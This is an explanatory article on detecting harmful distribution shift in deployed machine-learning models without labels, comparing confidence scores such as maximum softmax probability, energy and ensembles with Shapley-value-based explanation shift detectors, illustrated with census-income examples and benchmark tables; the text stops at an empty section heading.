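# Detecting harmful distribution shift: changes in feature attributions compared with confidence scores

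## Distribution shift, and when it does harm

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. The model uses a list of facts about a case, called features, to make a prediction. Its developers estimate its error rate by testing it on examples they held back from training, called the reference data. This estimate is reliable as long as new cases come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, the error rate may rise, fall or stay the same, and the direct way to find out is to compare the predictions with the correct answers, called labels. In many applications labels arrive late or not at all, so engineers have built detectors that don't need them. Some track the model's confidence, and a more recent kind tracks whether its predictions still depend on the same features.

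In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) set up the task of predicting from census survey records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task uses ten features and has separate data for every US state and every year from 2014 to 2018. When they trained a model on one state and tested it on the other 49, its accuracy could rise or fall. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy in later years. They could measure these changes because the survey records income.

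A lender that uses a model to screen loan applicants in a new state does not yet have labels, meaning repayment outcomes, to check the model's predictions against. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) explains that repayment becomes known only when the loan falls due, and never for applicants the lender refused, so even the labels that arrive are a biased sample. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), such a model has been making decisions for months by the time labels arrive.

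The harm done by waiting for labels depends on how long they take to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day. An alarm goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm goes off soon after the decline begins. With labels a week late, it lags by several steps of the simulation. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it does not go off before the simulation ends.

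Meanwhile the owner still has the inputs and the model. She can compare new inputs, predictions or feature attributions with old ones. A feature attribution is a vector that divides one prediction among the input features. For one applicant, a degree might add 0.2 to the predicted probability and short working hours might subtract 0.1. Under the best-known rule, the Shapley value, the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

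The common practice is to monitor the data for shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In a toy version of the income model, half the population holds a degree, and 80% of degree holders earn above $50,000, compared with 20% of everyone else. The model predicts "above" for degree holders and "below" for the rest. It misclassifies 20% of people, close to the 20.3% error of the better of the real models that Ding and colleagues trained on national data.

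Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y changes. In covariate shift, as *MAGDiff* (2023) defines it, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, 80% of people in the new state might hold degrees, but earn the same as degree holders did before. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. This would happen if high earners dropped from 50% to 30% of the population, but 80% of them still held degrees, as did 20% of low earners. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, graduate wages might fall so that only 65% of degree holders now clear the threshold, though as many people hold degrees as before.

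| | Hold a degree | Degree holders above $50,000 | Others above $50,000 | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Label shift | 38% | 63% | 10% | 20% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 65% | 20% | 27.5% |

The categories overlap. In the label-shift row, the chance that a degree holder earns above the threshold has dropped from 80% to 63%, so the relation between input and label has changed too. Usage also varies. Mougan Navarro's thesis uses "label shift" for a change in class shares while the inputs stay the same, which is a concept shift under the definitions above.

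The kind of shift to expect depends on the data. Covariate shift dominates in computer vision because people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from. In tabular data, the relation between input and label often changes because variables are missing and hidden factors drive both inputs and outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws this contrast between images and tables. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses New York and South Dakota as a test pair for the census task, and notes that both the inputs and their relation to income differ between the two states. An owner of the income model should therefore expect some concept shift. This is awkward because the concept shift is the one in the table that leaves the inputs exactly as they were.

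### Harm as a rise in error

The covariate shift in the table moves 30% of the population into a different combination of education and income but leaves the error at 20%. The concept shift moves only 7.5% and raises the error to 27.5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on this last column alone. They write R for the risk of a model, meaning its expected loss on some bounded measure such as the rate of wrong answers. A shift is harmful when

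$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon_{tol},$$

where $R_S$ is the risk on the source (the distribution of the reference data), $R_T$ the risk on the new data, and $\varepsilon_{tol}$ a tolerance that the user picks beforehand. Everything else is benign. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the concept shift in the table is harmful. With a tolerance of ten, none is.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition in the form that Podkopaev and Ramdas give for data that drift over time, which replaces the current risk with the average risk since deployment. The average can lag behind the current risk. If the toy model errs at 20% for ten weeks and at 27.5% from then on, the average reaches the 25% line twenty weeks after the change.

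No kind of shift is always harmless. The covariate shift above does no damage only because the model errs equally often on both groups. If it were wrong about 30% of degree holders and 10% of the rest, the same move from 50% to 80% degree holders would raise the error from 20% to 26%. Podkopaev and Ramdas make the same point about label shift with two simulated classes. Cutting the share of one class from 70% to 30% is benign when the classes lie far apart. But if the class centres are closer, so that the classes largely overlap, a change in class shares can noticeably hurt accuracy or can help, depending on the shares in the training data.

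One also cannot judge by eye whether a shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it images in which the digit was blurred, overlaid with a zigzag, or moved within the frame. Only moving the digit consistently pushed the error past a tolerance of ten points, even though it looks like the mildest change.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found harmless shifts that statistical tests detect with great certainty. They divided photographs of objects by camera angle, using one half of the circle as reference data and the other as new data. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier performed as well as before. They also tested the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose split had generally been assumed to be random. The sixes in the two sets differ in slant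 (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference does not harm the classifier's performance.

The opposite case, in which a model gets worse without a reliable warning, is the dangerous one. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal, including one that compared each of the 22 input features with its reference distribution. A useful monitor has to handle both cases. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) include this requirement in their problem statement. When the inputs have changed, the monitor should raise an alarm if the model does worse on them, but not if it still does well. Whether any label-free signal can meet this requirement in general depends on assumptions about the shift.

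### One input or a whole batch

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) frames it this way, and also covers the related task of predicting whether the model will get a given input wrong. Shift detection, despite its similar name, is the task of deciding whether a batch of new inputs as a whole follows the reference distribution.

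Success at detecting individual outliers does not carry over to detecting distribution shift, or the reverse. In the toy example's covariate shift, only the proportion of people with degrees changes. Each newcomer is ordinary, so a detector that examines people one at a time finds nothing unusual. Conversely, one corrupted record among 10,000 is clearly out of distribution but barely changes the distribution of the batch. Rabanser and colleagues tested cases in between by altering different fractions of the new images and measuring how often their best method detected the shift. With 1,000 new images, it detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one image in ten. They suggest that outlier detection may be better when only a small fraction of the images is affected.

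One can easily build a batch monitor from per-input scores, though, by comparing the scores of the reference inputs with those of the new inputs. The score can be a confidence score, such as the probability the model gives to its most likely class. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) includes one such comparison, a t-test (a test for a difference in means) on the uncertainty estimates of the two samples. Rabanser and colleagues used all of a classifier's class probabilities and tested each class separately. With 100 new images, this caught 47% of their simulated shifts, against 36% for the same test on raw pixels. A difference between the two samples in the model's outputs is called a prediction shift. One can compare attributions in the same way, except that each input contributes a vector with one entry per feature. A difference between the two sets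 of vectors is called an explanation shift.

### The tests and their error rates

All these comparisons are two-sample tests, which assess whether two samples come from the same distribution. When each input has a single score, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values z, between the share of reference scores at or below z and the share of new scores at or below z. If 30% of the reference inputs and 50% of the new ones have a confidence of at most 0.7, the gap at 0.7 is 0.2, so the statistic is at least 0.2. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the statistic if the distribution has not changed. It depends heavily on sample size. The gap needed for significance at the 5% level falls from about 0.19 with 100 scores in each sample to about 0.02 with 10,000. A system that handles many inputs will therefore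 find statistically significant shifts that require no action.

Running a KS test on each feature makes false alarms more likely as the number of features grows. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about half the time. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the level by the number of tests. Even with this correction, the tests miss changes in the relationship between features when each feature's own distribution stays the same. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) drew 50,000 pairs of normally distributed features with no correlation and 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2. The KS tests on the two features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so neither test detected the change.

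The classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) examines, tests all features at once. It labels every reference case 0 and every new case 1, trains a classifier on half of the pooled cases to tell the two apart, and scores it on the other half. If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier does no better than chance. The test needs a lot of data. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, it detected 21% of shifts with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000.

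Mougan and colleagues express the result as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random shifted case a higher score than a random unshifted one. If two shifted cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unshifted ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the detector ranks three of the four shifted-unshifted pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC also applies to per-input detectors, with OOD inputs as the shifted cases.

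AUC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector needs a single threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it alongside AUC. The name is misleading because "positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is a missed OOD input, and lower is better. The false alarms are the 5% of normal inputs that fail to pass, and they can outnumber the OOD inputs the detector catches. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR95 is 20%, the detector flags 80 OOD inputs and 495 normal ones.

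For a batch monitor, the false-alarm rate is the share of tests on unshifted data that end in an alarm. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but running it on fresh data every day for a month gives a 79% chance of at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a conventional confidence bound with a nominal error of 10% each time new data came in, and the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Their method uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the monitor's owner can check as often as she likes, but it needs labels.

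Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran common monitors for 30 simulated days on census income data that had not shifted. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. With the same increase in batch size, false alarms from a classifier test with an alarm threshold of 0.6 AUC fell from 3 days to 0.4. Singh also says the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without it. The effect of batch size is much better supported, and it means the same alarm threshold can raise a false alarm every day when batches are small.

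## Confidence as a signal: softmax probability, energy and ensembles

The last layer of a neural network classifier gives every class a score, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability the model assigns to any class. If three classes score 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the MSP is 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. The hope is that an unfamiliar input matches no class well, so the gaps between class scores shrink and the MSP falls.

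In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on images, text and speech. Correct predictions tended to have a higher MSP than wrong predictions or predictions on OOD inputs. But the MSP is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 0.91. It still separated noise from digits with an AUC of 0.90, because most real digits got even higher values. They attribute the high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives an MSP of 0.88. A monitor should therefore compare an MSP with those on the reference data rather than treat it as the probability that the prediction is right.

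### Energy

Softmax throws away the overall level of the class scores. Adding 3 to each score in the example gives 7, 5 and 4. Every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels, and the MSP is still 0.84. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

In their notation the energy is $-S$, and they flip the sign back before applying a threshold, so that a higher value means "more like the training data". In the example, S is 4.17 before the addition and 7.17 after it. S can also stay the same while the MSP changes. Three equal scores of 3.07 also give an S of 4.17, but the MSP is only one third. S measures how high the class scores are overall, whether or not one class stands out.

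The two scores are related by

$$\log \text{MSP} = f_{\max} - S.$$

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have both a high top score and a high S, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. They illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The network gives a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

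They also say that S is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning that common inputs should get high scores and rare ones low scores. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee this. The loss on one example is S minus the score of the correct class, so adding the same number to all the class scores leaves it unchanged, and a network could fit its training data equally well at any level of S. But training usually pushes S in the right direction. If the class scores could be adjusted directly, a small training step on an example would raise its S whenever the correct class already had the highest probability. This is a reason to expect energy to work, but it isn't a proof.

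Energy also depends on how a model represents its classes, which matters for tabular data. Logistic regression and most boosted-tree models for two classes produce one score for the positive class and implicitly fix the other at zero. S then equals $-\log(1-p)$, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class, so the energy score ranks inputs by p alone. For example, a person with a 90% predicted chance of earning above $50,000 gets an S of 2.30 and a person with a 10% chance gets 0.11, although the MSP is 0.9 for both.

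### Ensembles

Both scores come from a single model, while an ensemble adds a comparison between models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data and average their predicted probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Training each network on its own random resample of the data gave worse results, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

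The idea is that the training data force the members to agree on inputs like those they were trained on, and that elsewhere their random differences show. To measure this, let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With M members and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p).$$

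The first term is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and the second is their disagreement. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the same disagreement term without dividing by M.

Suppose one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Each has an MSP of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.39. Their average is 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.86, so the disagreement is 0.46. A monitor using either member alone would not flag this input.

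If both members had instead given 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, the ensemble's prediction would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. A familiar but ambiguous input should produce this pattern. In the toy income model, 80% of degree holders earn above the threshold, and well-trained members would all give that probability. Their uncertainty would reflect real variation in incomes, not shift.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the average prediction on letters rose as they added networks. Accuracy also improved. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

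### How the scores fail

Confidence can be high very far from the training data, where one would most like it to be low. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this problem affects nearly every network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each one the class scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If all of an input's features are multiplied by a growing number, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit, and the maximum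 softmax probability (MSP) approaches 1. In a two-class model, if the gap starts at zero and grows by 1 per step, the MSP passes 0.9999 within ten steps.

Energy has the same problem. If the leading score grows as the input moves away from the training data, S also grows, and the detector rates the input as increasingly typical. Each member of a ReLU ensemble also becomes confident, so disagreement helps only if the members predict different classes.

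Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, since pixel values are bounded. It matters more for tabular data, where a loan amount recorded in cents instead of dollars is a hundred times too large. By contrast, the output of a tree-based model stays constant beyond the outermost split, so a loan amount that is far too large gets the same confidence as the largest ones in the training data.

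The remedies for this overconfidence change the model. Hein and colleagues train the network to give every class equal probability on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that gets most of the probability far from the training data, and proves that confidence in the original classes can't become arbitrarily high. Neither helps someone who has to monitor a model without changing it, and rescaling the softmax after training doesn't work either.

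Confidence scores can miss shifted inputs that resemble the training data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits, its members agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text. The MSP distinguished words in tweets from newspaper words with an AUC of 0.80, but the AUC was only 0.61 for words in blogs, whose style is closer to newspapers. Whether such weak detection counts as a failure depends on how much harm the shift does. If the tagger labels blogs accurately, there is little reason to raise an alarm. But any digit the ensemble assigns to the letter "I" is wrong.

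The problem persists with better networks. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the MSP of a standard image network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The AUC was 0.88 for detecting nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, but 0.80 and 0.72 for two test sets whose classes resemble those of ImageNet.

The last layer also loses information. Before computing class scores, a network summarises the input in a feature vector z. The score of each class is the dot product of z with that class's weight vector, plus a constant, so a change in z that is perpendicular to all the weight vectors doesn't affect any score. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with 1,000 classes there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which z can move without changing the MSP, the energy or the prediction.

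Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested whether OOD images can be detected from what remains of z after removing the part that lies along the predicted class's weight vector. They compared the direction of this remainder with its average direction for training images of that class. On a ResNet-50, this comparison alone detected OOD images with an AUC of 0.843, against 0.820 for energy, and the two together reached 0.867. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, energy did better, with an AUC of 0.803 against 0.753 for the remainder.

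Scores like energy can still depend on part of the remainder, because Yang and colleagues remove only one class's direction and the other classes' scores use some of what is left. Their description of the remainder as invisible to such scores is therefore too strong. One of their networks, a vision transformer, has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its class scores could in principle preserve everything in z. In that case, much of the information loss comes from reducing the 1,000 scores to one number. In a two-class network, such as one that predicts income, the MSP depends on a single direction of z.

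Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If different inputs share the same score, their relative frequencies can change without changing the distribution of scores. For example, class scores of (4, 2, 1) and (3.07, 3.07, 3.07) both give an energy of 4.17. If inputs of the second kind replace many of the first in new data, the distribution of energy scores stays the same, even though the network favours one class for the first kind and none for the second.

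Even when the score moves, it gives little information about what has changed. Jaziri and colleagues compared the energy scores of several kinds of unfamiliar image on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Flipped photographs and photographs altered by an attack designed to cause errors scored fairly close to normal, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored further away. The histograms overlapped heavily, so an owner who sees only the energy score can't tell whether the cause is an attack or a flipped camera.

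Ensembles can also miss mistakes that all their members share. The members learn from the same data, and their disagreement is zero whenever they give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong. If graduate wages fall after training, for example, all five copies of an income model will keep giving degree holders the old probability. Adding members averages out their random differences but doesn't correct a shared mistake.

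### MSP against energy on current benchmarks

In 2020 energy looked like a better score than the MSP. Liu and colleagues compared the two on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of OOD images. The average FPR95, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, was 33% with energy and 51% with the MSP. The advantage in AUC was much smaller, 0.919 against 0.909, and the MSP had the higher AUC on two of the six sets.

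Recent tests on ImageNet have had more mixed results. The table gives figures from Yang and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) and *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The first six rows are convolutional networks, the older design, and the last five are transformers. Each figure is an average over five to eight sets of OOD images. The figures for Wang, Lu and colleagues are plain means of the paper's results on each set, because some of its printed averages don't match those results.

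| Network | Source | AUC, MSP | AUC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Wang and colleagues | 0.820 | 0.850 | 58.0% | 49.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 0.788 | 0.820 | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50d | Shijo and colleagues | 0.757 | 0.739 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| MobileNet | Wang and colleagues | 0.733 | 0.751 | 78.1% | 71.5% |
| MobileNetV3 | Shijo and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.836 | 75.0% | 64.3% |
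| EfficientNetV2 | Shijo and colleagues | 0.819 | 0.760 | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| ViT | Yang and colleagues | 0.799 | 0.793 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| ViT | Shijo and colleagues | 0.859 | 0.814 | 45.2% | 40.9% |
| Swin | Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.840 | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Swin | Shijo and colleagues | 0.837 | 0.822 | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| Eva | Shijo and colleagues | 0.880 | 0.869 | 40.9% | 34.8% |

For the convolutional networks, energy has both the better AUC and the better FPR95 in four of the six rows, and the MSP is better on both in the other two. For every transformer, the MSP has the higher AUC but energy has the lower FPR95. Since FPR95 allows false alarms on only 5% of normal images, energy is probably the better choice for transformer users who can tolerate few false alarms.

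Both scores miss many OOD images. Energy on the Eva network, the best result in the table, still accepts more than a third of them. On ResNet-50d, energy accepts 86%.

Shijo and colleagues explain why the order changes from one network to another. Both scores rise when the leading class's score rises, but raising another class's score lowers the MSP and raises the energy score. For example, an input with class scores (4, 3, 3) has a lower MSP than one with (4, 2, 1), 0.58 against 0.84, but a higher energy score, 4.55 against 4.17. The MSP therefore ranks the pair correctly if the (4, 3, 3) input is the OOD one, and the energy score does if the (4, 2, 1) input is.

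Which case is more common depends on the network. They sorted each image's 1,000 class scores from highest to lowest and found that the lower-ranked scores tended to be higher for OOD images in some networks and lower in others. Their method uses artificial OOD inputs to decide, for each network, which ranks to use and whether to add or subtract them. Its average FPR95 over their six networks is 47.8%, compared with 56.4% for energy and 58.3% for the MSP.

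Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though. Energy beats the MSP on ResNet-50 in two of the studies but loses to it on ResNet-50d, a slight variant. The test images are an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues used five of the six sets that Shijo and colleagues used. Training is a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues took their ResNet-50 weights from one software library, Shijo and colleagues took their ResNet-50d weights from another, and libraries train their networks with different recipes. Training one architecture in several ways would settle the question, but none of these studies does so. Until someone does, an owner choosing between the two scores has to test both on her own model.

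### Confidence as the shift grows

All of these benchmarks replace familiar images with images of something else. After deployment, the change is often more gradual, and the correct classes are still ones the model can predict, but the inputs get harder to recognize. The classic test of this is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity each. It then checked calibration, meaning whether predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To measure this, it sorted predictions into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, that group has a gap of 0.2.

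Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. A popular correction called temperature scaling divides all class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It made confidence match accuracy on undistorted images, but the gap between them widened again with more distortion. Confidence that matches accuracy on the reference data can therefore be badly off on shifted data, which is a problem for estimating accuracy from confidence.

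Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit.

It is less clear how far the ensembles' lead over single networks carries over to current models. The evidence for it comes from convolutional networks for images, and the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks in the table test only one network at a time. In those benchmarks, the best single-network score differs between convolutional networks and transformers, so the ensembles' lead may differ too.

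### The case for confidence scores

The best argument for the MSP and energy is that they require almost no extra computation. The network has already computed the class scores, so only a sum and a division or logarithm remain. The owner doesn't need an explainer (a program that computes feature attributions) or any stored training data beyond a sample of reference scores to set the threshold. Wang and Xiao timed several OOD detectors on single images, including the network's own computation. Some were about as fast as the MSP, but the slowest took three to five times as long. Ensembles need more computation and storage than other confidence scores because a five-member ensemble requires training, storing and running five networks.

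Each input also gets its own score, so a lender can send one doubtful application to a human while the other decisions go ahead. The lender does not have to wait for a batch large enough for a statistical test.

Confidence is also directly related to error. The MSP is the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction is right. The estimate is often too high, but it still ranks predictions usefully. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate right from wrong predictions on ordinary test data, and got AUCs of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10, 0.87 for CIFAR-100 and 0.82 for film reviews. For a monitor that should react only to harmful shift, the MSP is a better starting point than a score that just measures how unusual an input is.

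These scores rarely fail completely. Across the five combinations of network and training data that Yang and colleagues tested, the lowest average AUC was 0.744 for the MSP and 0.772 for energy. Several newer detectors did better in some settings but worse than guessing in others. ASH, which switches off weak features before computing the class scores, had an AUC of 0.808 on a small convolutional network but 0.368 on the vision transformer. On the same transformer, a detector based on the distance to similar training images had an AUC of 0.448 when it could compare with only 1% of the training data, and 0.778 with all of it.

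## Explanation shift: the detector and its tests on tabular data

A model can give two loan applicants the same 80% chance of repaying, one because of a high income and the other because of a long record of repaid loans. Any score computed from the probability alone is the same for both. Feature attributions can distinguish them because they give each prediction one number per feature. An explanation shift detector looks for changes in these numbers across a batch of applicants, which can occur even when the probabilities stay the same.

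### Shapley values

Explanation shift detectors usually use Shapley values as their feature attributions. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the amount divided is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

The rule starts with a value v(T) for every set of features T. This is the prediction one would expect for a case knowing only its features in T. Knowing none of them, one expects the average prediction. Knowing all of them, one expects the prediction itself. If N is the full set of p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

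$$S_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in T come before j when all p features are placed in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when j is added to the features before it.

Suppose an income model uses two features, whether a person has a degree and whether they work full time. Half the population has a degree, and half of each group works full time. The model gives these probabilities of earning above $50,000:

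| | Full time | Short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| No degree | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average prediction is 0.45, and the prediction for a degree holder with short hours is 0.55. Given only the degree, the expected prediction is 0.675, the mean of 0.80 and 0.55. Given only the short hours, it is 0.375. If the degree is considered first, it adds 0.225 and the hours then subtract 0.125. If the hours are considered first, they subtract 0.075 and the degree then adds 0.175. Averaging over the two orders gives the degree 0.20 and the hours −0.10.

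The two shares add up to 0.10, the prediction of 0.55 minus the average of 0.45. This property, called efficiency, holds for every case and every model, so two cases with different predictions must also differ in at least one attribution.

The detector also relies on a feature having an attribution of zero if it never changes the prediction. For example, a loan form may contain a question whose answer the model ignores. If applicants start to answer it differently, a test on the inputs may raise an alarm, but the attributions should not change.

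Whether an unused feature gets a Shapley value of zero depends on how one computes v(T). Mougan Navarro distinguishes two versions. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population. The observational version uses only people who share the known values, so it preserves correlations between features. Suppose a model uses only whether someone has a degree, predicting 0.8 for people who do and 0.2 for everyone else. Half the population has a degree, and 75% of degree holders work full time, compared with 25% of the rest. Learning that someone works full time raises the observational expectation from 0.50 to 0.65, because that person probably has a degree. For a degree holder who works full time, working hours therefore get a Shapley value of 0.075, although the model doesn't use them.

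Mougan Navarro acknowledges that the zero property holds only for the interventional version, but used the observational one for tree models. This probably affects the results little in practice, because the tree algorithm estimates the expectations by following the branches of each tree, so a feature that no branch tests still gets zero. Mougan and colleagues also compared the two versions on four census tasks, and the detector's results agreed to within about one part in a million. However, that comparison covered only linear models, and most of their experiments use trees.

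### From feature rankings to whole distributions

Monitoring a model through its attributions is older than the term "explanation shift". In *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020), Lundberg and colleagues used attributions to find which features were degrading a hospital model's performance over time. Mougan and colleagues credit them with the first use of explanations to detect changes in a model.

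Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a method that Amazon offers to customers who run models on its cloud service. It ranks the features by their overall attribution scores, once on the training data and once on new data, and compares the two rankings. The measure is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). If a(f) is the attribution score of feature f on the training data, $f_i$ the feature in position i of the training ranking and $f'_i$ the feature in position i of the new ranking, then

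$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDCG is 1 if the ranking hasn't changed and lower if features with high training scores have dropped in the ranking. Nigenda and colleagues include the scores so that NDCG falls more when an important feature drops than when a minor one does. The service raises an alert when NDCG is below 0.9.

With scores of 0.20 for a degree, 0.12 for working hours and 0.05 for age, the denominator is 0.301. If the two most important features, the degree and working hours, swap places, the numerator is 0.271 and NDCG is 0.902, which does not trigger an alert. If the whole order reverses, NDCG falls to 0.75, which does.

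The formula uses only the ranking from the new data. If every attribution doubles, the order stays the same and NDCG stays at 1. Mougan and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a model of $X_1^2 X_2$, where both features are normally distributed around 1. They added 1 to both features and compared 50,000 old cases with 50,000 new ones. The two features kept the same order even though their attributions had clearly changed.

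In 2022, Mougan and colleagues proposed comparing the full distributions of attributions, and introduced the term "explanation shift". In their first version, they applied a KS test to each feature's attributions separately. KS tests on the inputs had missed a change in the correlation between two features, but when they trained a model to predict the product of those features, KS tests on its attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. They also presented explanation shift as an indicator of falling accuracy, but withdrew that claim in the 2025 journal version.

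### How the detector works

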